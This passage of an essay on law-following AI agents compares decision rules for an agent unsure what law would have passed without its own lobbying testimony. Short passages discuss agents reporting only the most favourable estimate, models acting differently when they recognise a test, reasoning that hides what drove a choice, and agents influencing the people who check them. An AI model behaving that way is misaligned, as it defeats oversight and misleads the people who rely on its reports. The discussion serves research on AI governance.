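Averaging over candidate laws can hide a serious possibility behind several harmless ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safeguard that judges each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the evidence, and keeps the nth theory if

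pₙ ≥ α(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The safeguard then rejects an action if any remaining theory gives it a probability of harm above a fixed limit.

In the sign-off bill example, violating the uninfluenced law counts as harm. If α is 0.1, all three candidate laws remain, and the safeguard rejects the closure because it would certainly violate B. If α is 0.3, only A remains, and the safeguard allows the closure.

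Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. If the designer sets α below δ times the true theory's starting probability, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm never exceeds the most pessimistic estimate among the remaining theories. This guarantee requires a great deal of caution. If δ is 0.05 and the true law's starting probability was 0.17, α has to be below 0.0085, so the agent could disregard B only if B's probability fell below about 1 per cent.

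They tested the method on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. With α close to 1, the safeguard rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, and the agent survived but earned little. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a safeguard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions if it accepted a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 such actions in a row carry a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

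Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Caution about the uninfluenced law would be harder to reduce, because new evidence may not help. Two theories that predict the same observations keep the same relative probability however much data arrives, even if they disagree about how the vote would have gone without the testimony.

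New evidence often resolves an ordinary legal doubt. In a simulation described in *Normative active inference* (2025), a driving agent comes to a solid line and doesn't know whether an emergency permits it to cross. It stays in its lane, with low confidence, and hearing a siren would settle the question. No comparable evidence is available for a law that the chamber never passed.

### Rules that need no probabilities

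Every rule so far relies on estimates such as 0.17, which an AI system can produce even with almost no evidence. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) observes that early legal expert systems failed because they couldn't handle uncertainty, while today's systems fail because they can't recognise when they have too little information.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right decision rule depends on what information is available. They draw an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where one might maximise expected value when the probabilities are known, but choose the option with the best worst outcome when they are completely unknown. The second situation is a form of *deep uncertainty*, in which no single set of probabilities, or no full list of possibilities, can be defended.

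Under the strictest rule for deep uncertainty, the agent takes an action only if no candidate law forbids it. Here that means sign-off, which all three laws permit.

A rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald chooses the action with the smallest worst loss:

minₐ maxₛ c(a, s).

The most that closing can cost is 5, and the most that sign-off can cost is 1, so this rule also favours sign-off.

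Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed looking at *regret*, which is how much more an action costs than the best action would have cost under the same law:

r(a, s) = c(a, s) − minᵦ c(b, s),

where b ranges over all the available actions. The agent then chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

| | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
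| Close at once | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Get sign-off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules select sign-off here, but they can disagree. If sign-off always carried a loss of 4, that would still be less than closing's worst loss of 5. An agent following Wald's rule would therefore accept a loss of 4 every time to avoid losing one more under B. The greatest regret would be 1 for closing and 4 for sign-off, so Savage's rule would favour closing.

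Savage's rule has its own weakness, which is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Keep the cost of sign-off at 4, and suppose that the bill, with or without the exemption, also lets firms freeze accounts. Freezing the account then costs nothing under A and B, but costs 10 under C, because it would have been illegal without the bill. Its greatest regret is therefore 10, so the agent rejects it. But closing the account now has a regret of 5 under B, where freezing it would have cost nothing. The greatest regret of sign-off is still 4, so the agent switches from closing to sign-off. This breaks a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency, under which a permissible option remains permissible when other options are removed.

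Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for long-range policy. An analyst tests a plan in many scenarios, looks for the ones where it does badly, and revises it. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in most scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any.

If a cost of up to 2 is tolerable, sign-off passes under all three candidate laws and closing passes under two. The analyst would then vary other conditions, such as the amount of fraud. She might find that sign-off costs 6 during a wave of fraud, because thieves empty accounts while the agent waits for an employee. The firm could use this result to improve the plan by keeping more staff on call at such times.

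The result of this rule depends on the limit set for what is tolerable and on the choice of scenarios. If sign-off cost 3, sign-off would fail under every law, while closing the account would still pass under two, so the agent would close it. Counting scenarios can also reintroduce probabilities unnoticed. An analyst who writes 90 scenarios with B and 10 with A or C has in effect given B a probability of 90 per cent.

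### Candidate laws that conflict

Sign-off does well partly because no candidate law forbids it, but some choices have no such option. Suppose the agent also testified on a bill about the records of closed accounts, and the chamber left firms free to keep or delete them. Without the testimony, the chamber might have required firms to delete the records after 30 days to protect customers' privacy, or to keep them for five years so that customers could use them in court.

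On the thirtieth day the agent can't obey both candidate laws, so the rule of obeying every candidate leaves it no permitted action. Suppose the deletion law has a probability of 0.6 and the retention law 0.4, and that wrongly deleting records does more harm than wrongly keeping them because nobody can restore deleted records.

| | Cost under the deletion law | Cost under the retention law | Expected cost | Worst loss |
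|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Keep them | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Seal them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we leave out the last row for now, deleting has a 40 per cent chance of breaking the uninfluenced law and keeping has a 60 per cent chance, so a cap of 5 or 20 per cent on that chance forbids both. If the agent then picked the option less likely to be a violation, it would delete the records and risk the most serious harm. Under the rules based on expected cost, worst loss and regret, it would keep them. But if the two mistakes were equally bad, the worst-loss and regret rules would not favour either option, and the agent would need to know which law was more likely.

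The last row is a compromise in which the agent gives its only copy to an outside custodian, who releases it only under a court order. This is a small breach of the deletion law, because a copy still exists, and of the retention law, because customers can't easily get at it. The compromise ranks first under all three cost-based rules. It ranks last under a rule based only on the probability of a violation, since it is certain to break one law or the other.

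The philosopher Frank Jackson described a similar case in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will nearly cure it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. An agent that only tried to maximise its chance of full compliance would make the same mistake as a doctor who prescribed one of the other two.

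### Too many candidate laws, or too few

If an agent may take only those actions that every candidate law permits, a long list of candidates can rule out almost everything. If the chamber could have passed any of 200 laws, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of forbidding a given action, the chance that none of them forbids it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Even asking an employee to sign off on an action could be ruled out, because one of the laws might stop employees from looking at a customer's account without her consent.

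The rules based on worst loss and greatest regret have a version of the same problem. Under either rule, one far-fetched law on the agent's list can determine what it does, no matter how unlikely that law is. A law that made a wrongful closure a serious crime, with a loss of 1,000, would have this effect.

The natural remedy is to drop the least likely laws. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals that agents ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities, and notes that these proposals allow absolute moral rules to give guidance under risk. People routinely do something similar. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that nobody can keep a mass of unsettled questions in mind, so we turn uncertainty into probabilities, or simply into beliefs. An AI agent may be able to consider more possibilities than a person, but it can't consider all of them.

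An agent that dismisses unlikely laws one at a time can miss a large combined risk. Suppose 100 versions of a strict bill, differing only in their wording, each have a probability of 0.5 per cent, and the agent ignores anything below 1 per cent. It would ignore all of them, although together they give a 50 per cent chance that the closure is illegal. The agent should therefore add up the probabilities of all the laws that forbid an action before deciding whether the risk is small enough to ignore. An agent without even rough probabilities can't do this.

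The list of candidate laws can also be too short. The three here leave out the narrower exemption that the sponsor might have offered to win another vote. No rule can protect the agent from a law it hasn't thought of, but the agent could reserve some probability, say 10 per cent, for laws missing from the list and assume that half of them would forbid the closure. That adds 5 percentage points to the risk, enough on its own to reach a 5 per cent cap. Both figures are guesses, but so is the zero probability that the agent assigns to missing laws if it leaves them out.

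### Ranges of probabilities

The agent can use a range of estimates instead of choosing a single estimate or making none. Philosophers call such ranges *imprecise probabilities* and represent them as a set of probability distributions, each compatible with the evidence.

A range could come from the vote forecast. The chance that the exemption would have failed was between 0.19 and 0.59, depending on how likely each doubtful supporter was to vote no. If it had failed, the strict bill's chance of passing might have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, instead of exactly one half. The probability of B is then between 0.19 × 0.2 and 0.59 × 0.8, or about 0.04 to 0.47. Closing the account has an expected loss of between 0.19 and 2.36, compared with 1 for sign-off, so closing is better under some of the distributions and worse under others.

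The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to act on such a set. On one view, there is simply no definite answer about what the agent ought to do. On another, an option is permissible if at least one distribution favours it, so the agent may do either. That would suit the firm very well, because the worse the evidence, the more the agent could do. A third approach, suited to an agent that dislikes not knowing the odds, is to choose the option whose highest expected cost is smallest:

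minₐ maxₚ Σₛ p(s) × c(a, s),

where p ranges over every distribution in the set. Here that means sign-off, at 1 against 2.36.

This formula reduces to the expected-cost rule if the set contains only one distribution, and to Wald's rule if the set contains every possible distribution, including one that gives B probability 1. Evidence narrows the set, which moves the agent from Wald's rule towards the expected-cost rule.

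Suppose the agent can prove from the log that two of the four doubtful supporters never heard the testimony, even second-hand. The chance that the exemption would have failed is then at most 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If the agent can also show from past votes that the strict bill had at most an even chance, B has a probability of at most 0.18. The highest expected loss from closing the account falls to 0.90, and the agent may close it.

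So under this rule the firm benefits from keeping good records, unlike under the permissive rule. But someone still has to decide where the range ends. Raising the limit for the strict bill from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the highest expected cost to 1.08 and reverse the decision. Very wide ranges also bring back the paralysis that obeying every candidate law can cause.

| Rule | What the agent needs to know | Choice for the account | Where it fails |
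|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Probabilities and costs | Close | Large gains can justify a known violation |
| Cap of 5 per cent | Probability of a violation | Sign-off | May forbid every option; ignores how serious a violation is |
| Cap of 20 per cent | Probability of a violation | Close | The same, and small risks add up sooner |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α = 0.1 | Probability of each law, and of harm under it | Sign-off | Stays cautious if evidence can't rule laws out |
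| Obey every candidate law | Full list of laws | Sign-off | Conflicting laws or a long list |
| Smallest worst loss | List of laws and costs | Sign-off | One far-fetched law can decide everything |
| Smallest greatest regret | List of laws, and the cost of every option | Sign-off | Rejected options can change the choice |
| Tolerable in most scenarios | Scenarios and a limit on cost | Sign-off | Depends on who writes the scenarios |
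| Smallest highest expected cost | Ranges of probabilities, and costs | Sign-off | Depends on where the ranges end |

A developer could combine rules, starting with a cap applied to the top of the range so that poor evidence never gives the agent more freedom. Among the options that pass, the agent would choose the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If none passes, it would choose among all the options in the same way. With a 5 per cent cap and the original range, the agent would get sign-off for the account, because B could have a probability of 0.47. For the records, where every option is over the cap, it would give the sealed copy to the custodian.

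## What to assume, whom to ask and when to wait

Most of these decision rules need numbers that the agent may be unable to justify, and the firm gains whenever the agent picks generous ones. A developer can reduce this problem with a *default rule*, which the agent follows when its evidence does not settle which law would have been in force.

### Three default rules

One option is a presumption for enacted law, under which the agent follows the law in force unless there is evidence of material influence, meaning influence that could have changed the result. If the vote was 31 to 29, evidence that the testimony reached one wavering supporter is enough to defeat the presumption. The agent then needs another rule to decide what to do.

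The agent could also follow the enacted law or the uninfluenced law, whichever restricts it more. If it can't tell what the uninfluenced law is, it has to use the strictest candidate that the evidence doesn't rule out. For the account, that is B (the bill without the exemption), so the agent gets sign-off.

Alternatively, the developer could bar the agent from relying on any loosening of the law that it helped bring about. An agent that had argued for the exemption and the court's broad reading of it would act as if neither applied to it. It would not have to work out what the chamber would have done without its influence. "Helped" could mean taking part or making a difference, and the table uses the first meaning. Its last column assumes that the testimony reached three members and nobody else, even second-hand.

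| Default rule | Exemption passed 31–29 | Exemption passed 50–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted law, unless influence was material | Presumption fails, so another rule decides | Close at once |
| Stricter law | Get sign-off | Close at once |
| No benefit from one's own influence | Get sign-off | Get sign-off |

### The murderer's inheritance

In 1882, 16-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of a large estate. Elmer feared the old man was about to disinherit him. The lower courts let him keep the inheritance, but New York's highest court reversed them in 1889. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, but he ruled against Elmer because no one may profit from his own wrong.

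Earl partly relied on guessing what the lawmakers would have said if asked about murderers, which is the kind of guess Thomas and Kavanaugh distrust. But he also made an argument that doesn't need this guess. Elmer might have died before his grandfather, or his grandfather might have changed the will, so Elmer was never certain to inherit. Earl didn't estimate how likely the inheritance had been. By killing his grandfather, Elmer had made it impossible to know whether he would otherwise have inherited, and the court made him bear that uncertainty. An agent is in a similar position if its testimony prevented anyone from seeing how the chamber would have voted without it.

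Judge Gray dissented because he thought the court was writing a new will for the dead man and adding to a punishment that the law had already fixed. Most American courts at first rejected the decision for similar reasons. Earl replied that the ruling took nothing from Elmer and only stopped him from acquiring property by his crime. Earl's reply also applies to the agent if the chamber would otherwise have passed the strict bill. But if the chamber would have passed no bill (candidate law C), denying the exemption leaves the agent worse off than if it had kept quiet.

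New York has since applied the principle to indirect gains. In the case described in New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014), the man would have received his mother-in-law's estate through his wife, who died after her. A developer could similarly extend the rule to all of a firm's agents, so that one agent can't lobby for an exemption that another uses.

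The analogy is weakened by the fact that Elmer committed a crime, while the agent only testified. Farrell Fritz's *The Slayer Rule Revisited* notes that people who kill by accident or in self-defence don't lose their inheritance. *Riggs* therefore supports the rule most clearly for an agent that deceived or bribed the chamber. If the testimony was honest, a better reason for the rule is Kolt and colleagues' objection that AI systems lack the legitimate authority to shape the law that governs them. This objection doesn't require wrongdoing, but it isn't decisive, because the chamber did have authority and chose to pass the exemption.

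### When neither law is stricter

A law that requires sign-off is clearly stricter on the agent than one that doesn't. Other laws are harder to rank because one person's right imposes a duty on someone else, as the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld explained in 1913.

Suppose two people share an account and only one asks to close it. After the agent's testimony, the legislature requires firms to close a shared account when either holder asks. Without the testimony, it would have prohibited closure unless both agreed. The agent can't obey both laws, and neither is stricter, because the enacted law protects the holder who wants to leave and the law it would have passed protects the one who wants to stay.

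If the enacted law had only *allowed* firms to close the account at one holder's request, the agent could have complied with both laws by waiting for both holders' consent. So the stricter-law rule works when one law permits what the other forbids, but not when one requires it. The no-benefit rule also fails if dropping the requirement for the second holder's consent counts as a loosening, because the agent would then have to refuse the closure and break the enacted law. Counterfactual binding only adds to the ordinary duty to obey the law in force, so here the agent has to follow the enacted law.

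### Who has to prove what

If the no-benefit rule applies only when the agent made a difference, someone has to prove whether it did. Under the same-decision test, once the log shows that the agent took part, the agent would have to prove that the decision would have been the same without it. If the log is incomplete, the no-benefit rule should apply.

The outcome of a case can depend on the standard of proof. In the vote forecast, the exemption had a 0.66 chance of passing without the testimony, within a range of 0.41 to 0.81. If the agent has to show that passage was more likely than not, it succeeds when the standard is applied to the single estimate but fails when it is applied to the bottom of the range. If the log removes the doubt about two of the four uncertain supporters, the estimate rises to 0.81 and the range to 0.64–0.90. The agent then meets that standard on both figures, but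 it would still fail a 75 per cent standard applied to the bottom of the range.

A higher standard, such as 75 per cent instead of 50, makes it harder for an agent to succeed by trying several methods and reporting the most favourable estimate. Suppose the true chance is 40 per cent, and each method gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around that figure. A single estimate will exceed 50 per cent about 16 per cent of the time. If the agent picks the highest of ten independent estimates, it will exceed 50 per cent about 82 per cent of the time, but it will exceed 75 per cent only about 0.2 per cent of the time. However, honest agents will also fail the higher standard more often. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a single estimate will reach 75 per cent less than a third of the time. Fixing the method before the vote, and having someone else apply it, would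 prevent the agent from choosing among estimates without raising the standard.

*Law-Following AI* raises the related problem of telling a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. The agent's own explanation can't settle this. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to experiments in which models behaved differently when they recognised a test, a danger she calls "performative compliance". She also warns that a model's written reasoning may leave out the steps that determined its choice. The agent should therefore have to meet its burden with evidence that others can check, such as a party's vote count from before the hearing.

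### Lenity and fair notice

Putting the burden on the agent is the opposite of how criminal law treats people. Sidhu (2025), in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, explains the two main protections defendants have. *Fair notice* requires a criminal statute to be clear enough that people can understand its limits and choose to stay within them. In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that South Carolina had violated this requirement by convicting sit-in protesters of trespass. Under the rule of *lenity*, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant.

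Lawyers disagree about how much doubt lenity requires. SCOTUSblog contrasts the older view, that reasonable doubt about a statute's reach is enough, with a 1974 opinion that referred to "grievous ambiguity". Legislatures can limit the rule. According to *Law, Language and Lenity*, New York and California eliminated it more than a century ago. *Lenity and the Constitution* (2019) tentatively concludes that Congress could reduce it to a tiebreaker but not eliminate it.

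The best argument for extending lenity to AI agents is that it also serves purposes other than protecting the defendant. *Major-Questions Lenity* (Johnson, 2025) bases it on the separation of powers, under which the legislature should decide important questions of policy. That reason applies whoever the defendant is. If a court shouldn't stretch a prohibition beyond what the legislature enacted, it seems even worse for a developer to enforce one that the legislature never enacted. Resolving every doubt against the agent also burdens the people who rely on it, who may have had no warning.

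On the other side, an agent does not fear prison, can read every published statute and knows what it argued for. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on AI agents even if the agents have no rights, so an agent could not claim lenity as a right. The agent may also have caused the ambiguity. If it could suggest the word "routine" and then benefit from every doubt about its meaning, it would have a reason to draft vaguely. Contract law often deals with this problem by reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it.

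Lenity also differs from a default rule because courts apply it when deciding whether to punish someone, and it doesn't guide her choice beforehand. A careful employee who can't tell whether the law requires sign-off may get it anyway, even if lenity would protect her if she didn't. So courts can resolve doubts about the enacted law in people's favor even if agents resolve doubts about the uninfluenced law against themselves. No court should punish a person for breaking the uninfluenced law, since she could have had no notice of it.

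Agents still need a fixed way to handle ambiguity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports early success in making models more consistent by using prompts based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. A presumption for or against the agent would limit its choice of readings, but only a presumption against it removes its gain from vague wording.

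### Asking a human authority

In 2022 O'Keefe proposed that an agent should recognise when it faces too much legal uncertainty and then seek guidance from a legal adviser, who could be human or AI. Asking is unusually easy when the question is about closing the account, because an employee who reviews and approves the closure has given the sign-off that candidate law B requires, but most questions need someone with more authority than that employee.

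| Whom to ask | What they can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's employee | Whether to go ahead with this closure | Works for the firm that benefits |
| An independent lawyer | Nothing finally, but can predict a court's reading | Has no special knowledge of the chamber |
| A regulator | How it will enforce the statute | The agent may have lobbied it too |
| A court | What the enacted law means | Slow, and unlikely to rule on a statute nobody passed |
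| The legislature | What the agent's duties will be from now on | Has little time |

Nobody listed in the table knows what the law would have been without the AI's influence. But a regulator with the power to let the agent rely on the exemption could still do so, as could a chamber voting again after disclosure.

Unreliable advice can still be valuable. In the earlier example, closing the account cost 5 under B, getting sign-off always cost 1, and B had a probability of 0.17, so the lowest expected cost was 0.85. A perfectly reliable adviser would reduce that to 0.17, because the agent would get sign-off only under B. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time under every candidate law would reduce it to about 0.47. That saving of 0.38 may not cover a lawyer's time for one account, but the agent could use the same answer for a thousand closures under the same statute. An adviser who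 only repeats the agent's own view would save nothing.

*Learning When Not to Decide* describes automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a system's suggestions, and the opposite error of dismissing useful ones. If an employee approves the agent's recommendation of a closure within seconds, the approval is a weak check. The firm could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them recommendations it knows are wrong.

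The agent may also have influenced the authority before asking. The committee chair heard the agent's testimony, and a regulator may have adopted guidance that the agent drafted. An AI adviser may run on the same model as the agent. The agent can use the log to look for someone it never approached, and that person should hear the opposing arguments as well as the agent's.

For disputes about the law that governs AI agents, *Law-Following AI* suggests a panel of federal trial judges chosen at random from around the country. The panel is meant to keep one judge's view from changing how every agent behaves. Random selection would also make it harder for an agent to influence the judges who will decide. If the agent has influenced everyone who could answer, it should not treat the answer as independent evidence and should fall back on the default rule.

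### Waiting and reversible acts

Suppose that waiting costs c a day, that each day brings a probability p of a reliable answer, and that the answer would save V. Another day's wait is worthwhile only if

p × V > c.

If V is 0.68, the saving from the perfect adviser, and c is 0.05, the daily chance of an answer has to exceed about 7 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile. A lawyer might reply that quickly. Louisiana's court took 17 months to answer a question certified by a federal court, which is an average daily chance of about 0.2 per cent. If many closures depend on the question, the agent should put it to the court but keep getting sign-off in the meantime.

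Waiting without asking anyone is less useful. Other states may vote on similar bills, or a member's papers may show how she had planned to vote. But legislators also forget, and more courts may come to rely on the influenced ruling. Waiting can also be illegal, for example if a statute gives the firm 24 hours to act on suspected fraud and the agent does nothing.

A reversible act can limit the harm while the agent waits. The agent could block large withdrawals and leave ordinary payments alone instead of closing the account. This is easier to undo than a full freeze, which might make a customer miss a rent payment and lose her home even if the firm later unfreezes the account. Reversibility therefore depends on the effects on the customer as well as on what the software can undo. The act must also be lawful. In one version of the example, freezing an account would have been illegal without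 the bill.

### Rules that nobody published

A customer can find the exemption in the sign-off statute, but she can't look up the rule the agent follows. That rule changes when the agent revises the estimates behind it, and it may differ between two firms' agents. Kolt, drawing on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, argues that rules which AI agents adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity that law requires. Kolt concludes that such rules would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law.

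The agent also sets aside the exemption that a real legislature voted for and follows the uninfluenced law, which nobody voted for. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and eventually erode the rule of law. This is a serious objection to counterfactual binding, because O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own principles partly for its democratic legitimacy and authoritative texts, and the uninfluenced law has neither.

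But an agent can restrain itself without breaking the enacted law. The exemption allows firms to close accounts without sign-off but doesn't require them to. Companies often do more than the law demands, and nobody accuses them of overriding the legislature. Kolt and colleagues themselves describe legal compliance as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI. The developer can also publish the restraint in a sentence, such as "This agent argued for the exemption, so it always gets sign-off." The no-benefit rule is the easiest of the three to publish if taking part is enough to trigger it, because it then depends on a recorded fact instead of an estimate.

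The reply fails when the enacted law requires what the uninfluenced law forbids, as with the shared account. It is also weak when the legislature had a good reason for granting a freedom. If the chamber passed the exemption so that firms could stop thefts quickly, an agent that waits for sign-off obeys the statute but defeats its purpose, and the delay harms theft victims. The number of agents matters too, because if firms that lobbied for the exemption handle 80 per cent of all closures and their agents all decline to use it, those agents have come close to repealing it.

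The reply is weakest in government. An agent deciding claims for a public benefit might have helped persuade the legislature to drop a requirement for certain documents. A woman without those documents would then have a legal right to the benefit that she would not have had under the uninfluenced law, and the agent would violate that right if it refused to pay. Many statutes that let an agency pay a benefit also oblige it to pay everyone who qualifies, so withholding payment is often unlawful. Yet the case for law-following AI is strongest in government. The agent has to pay her, so a developer who wants to keep such agents from shaping their own duties has to keep them out of the debate before the legislature votes.
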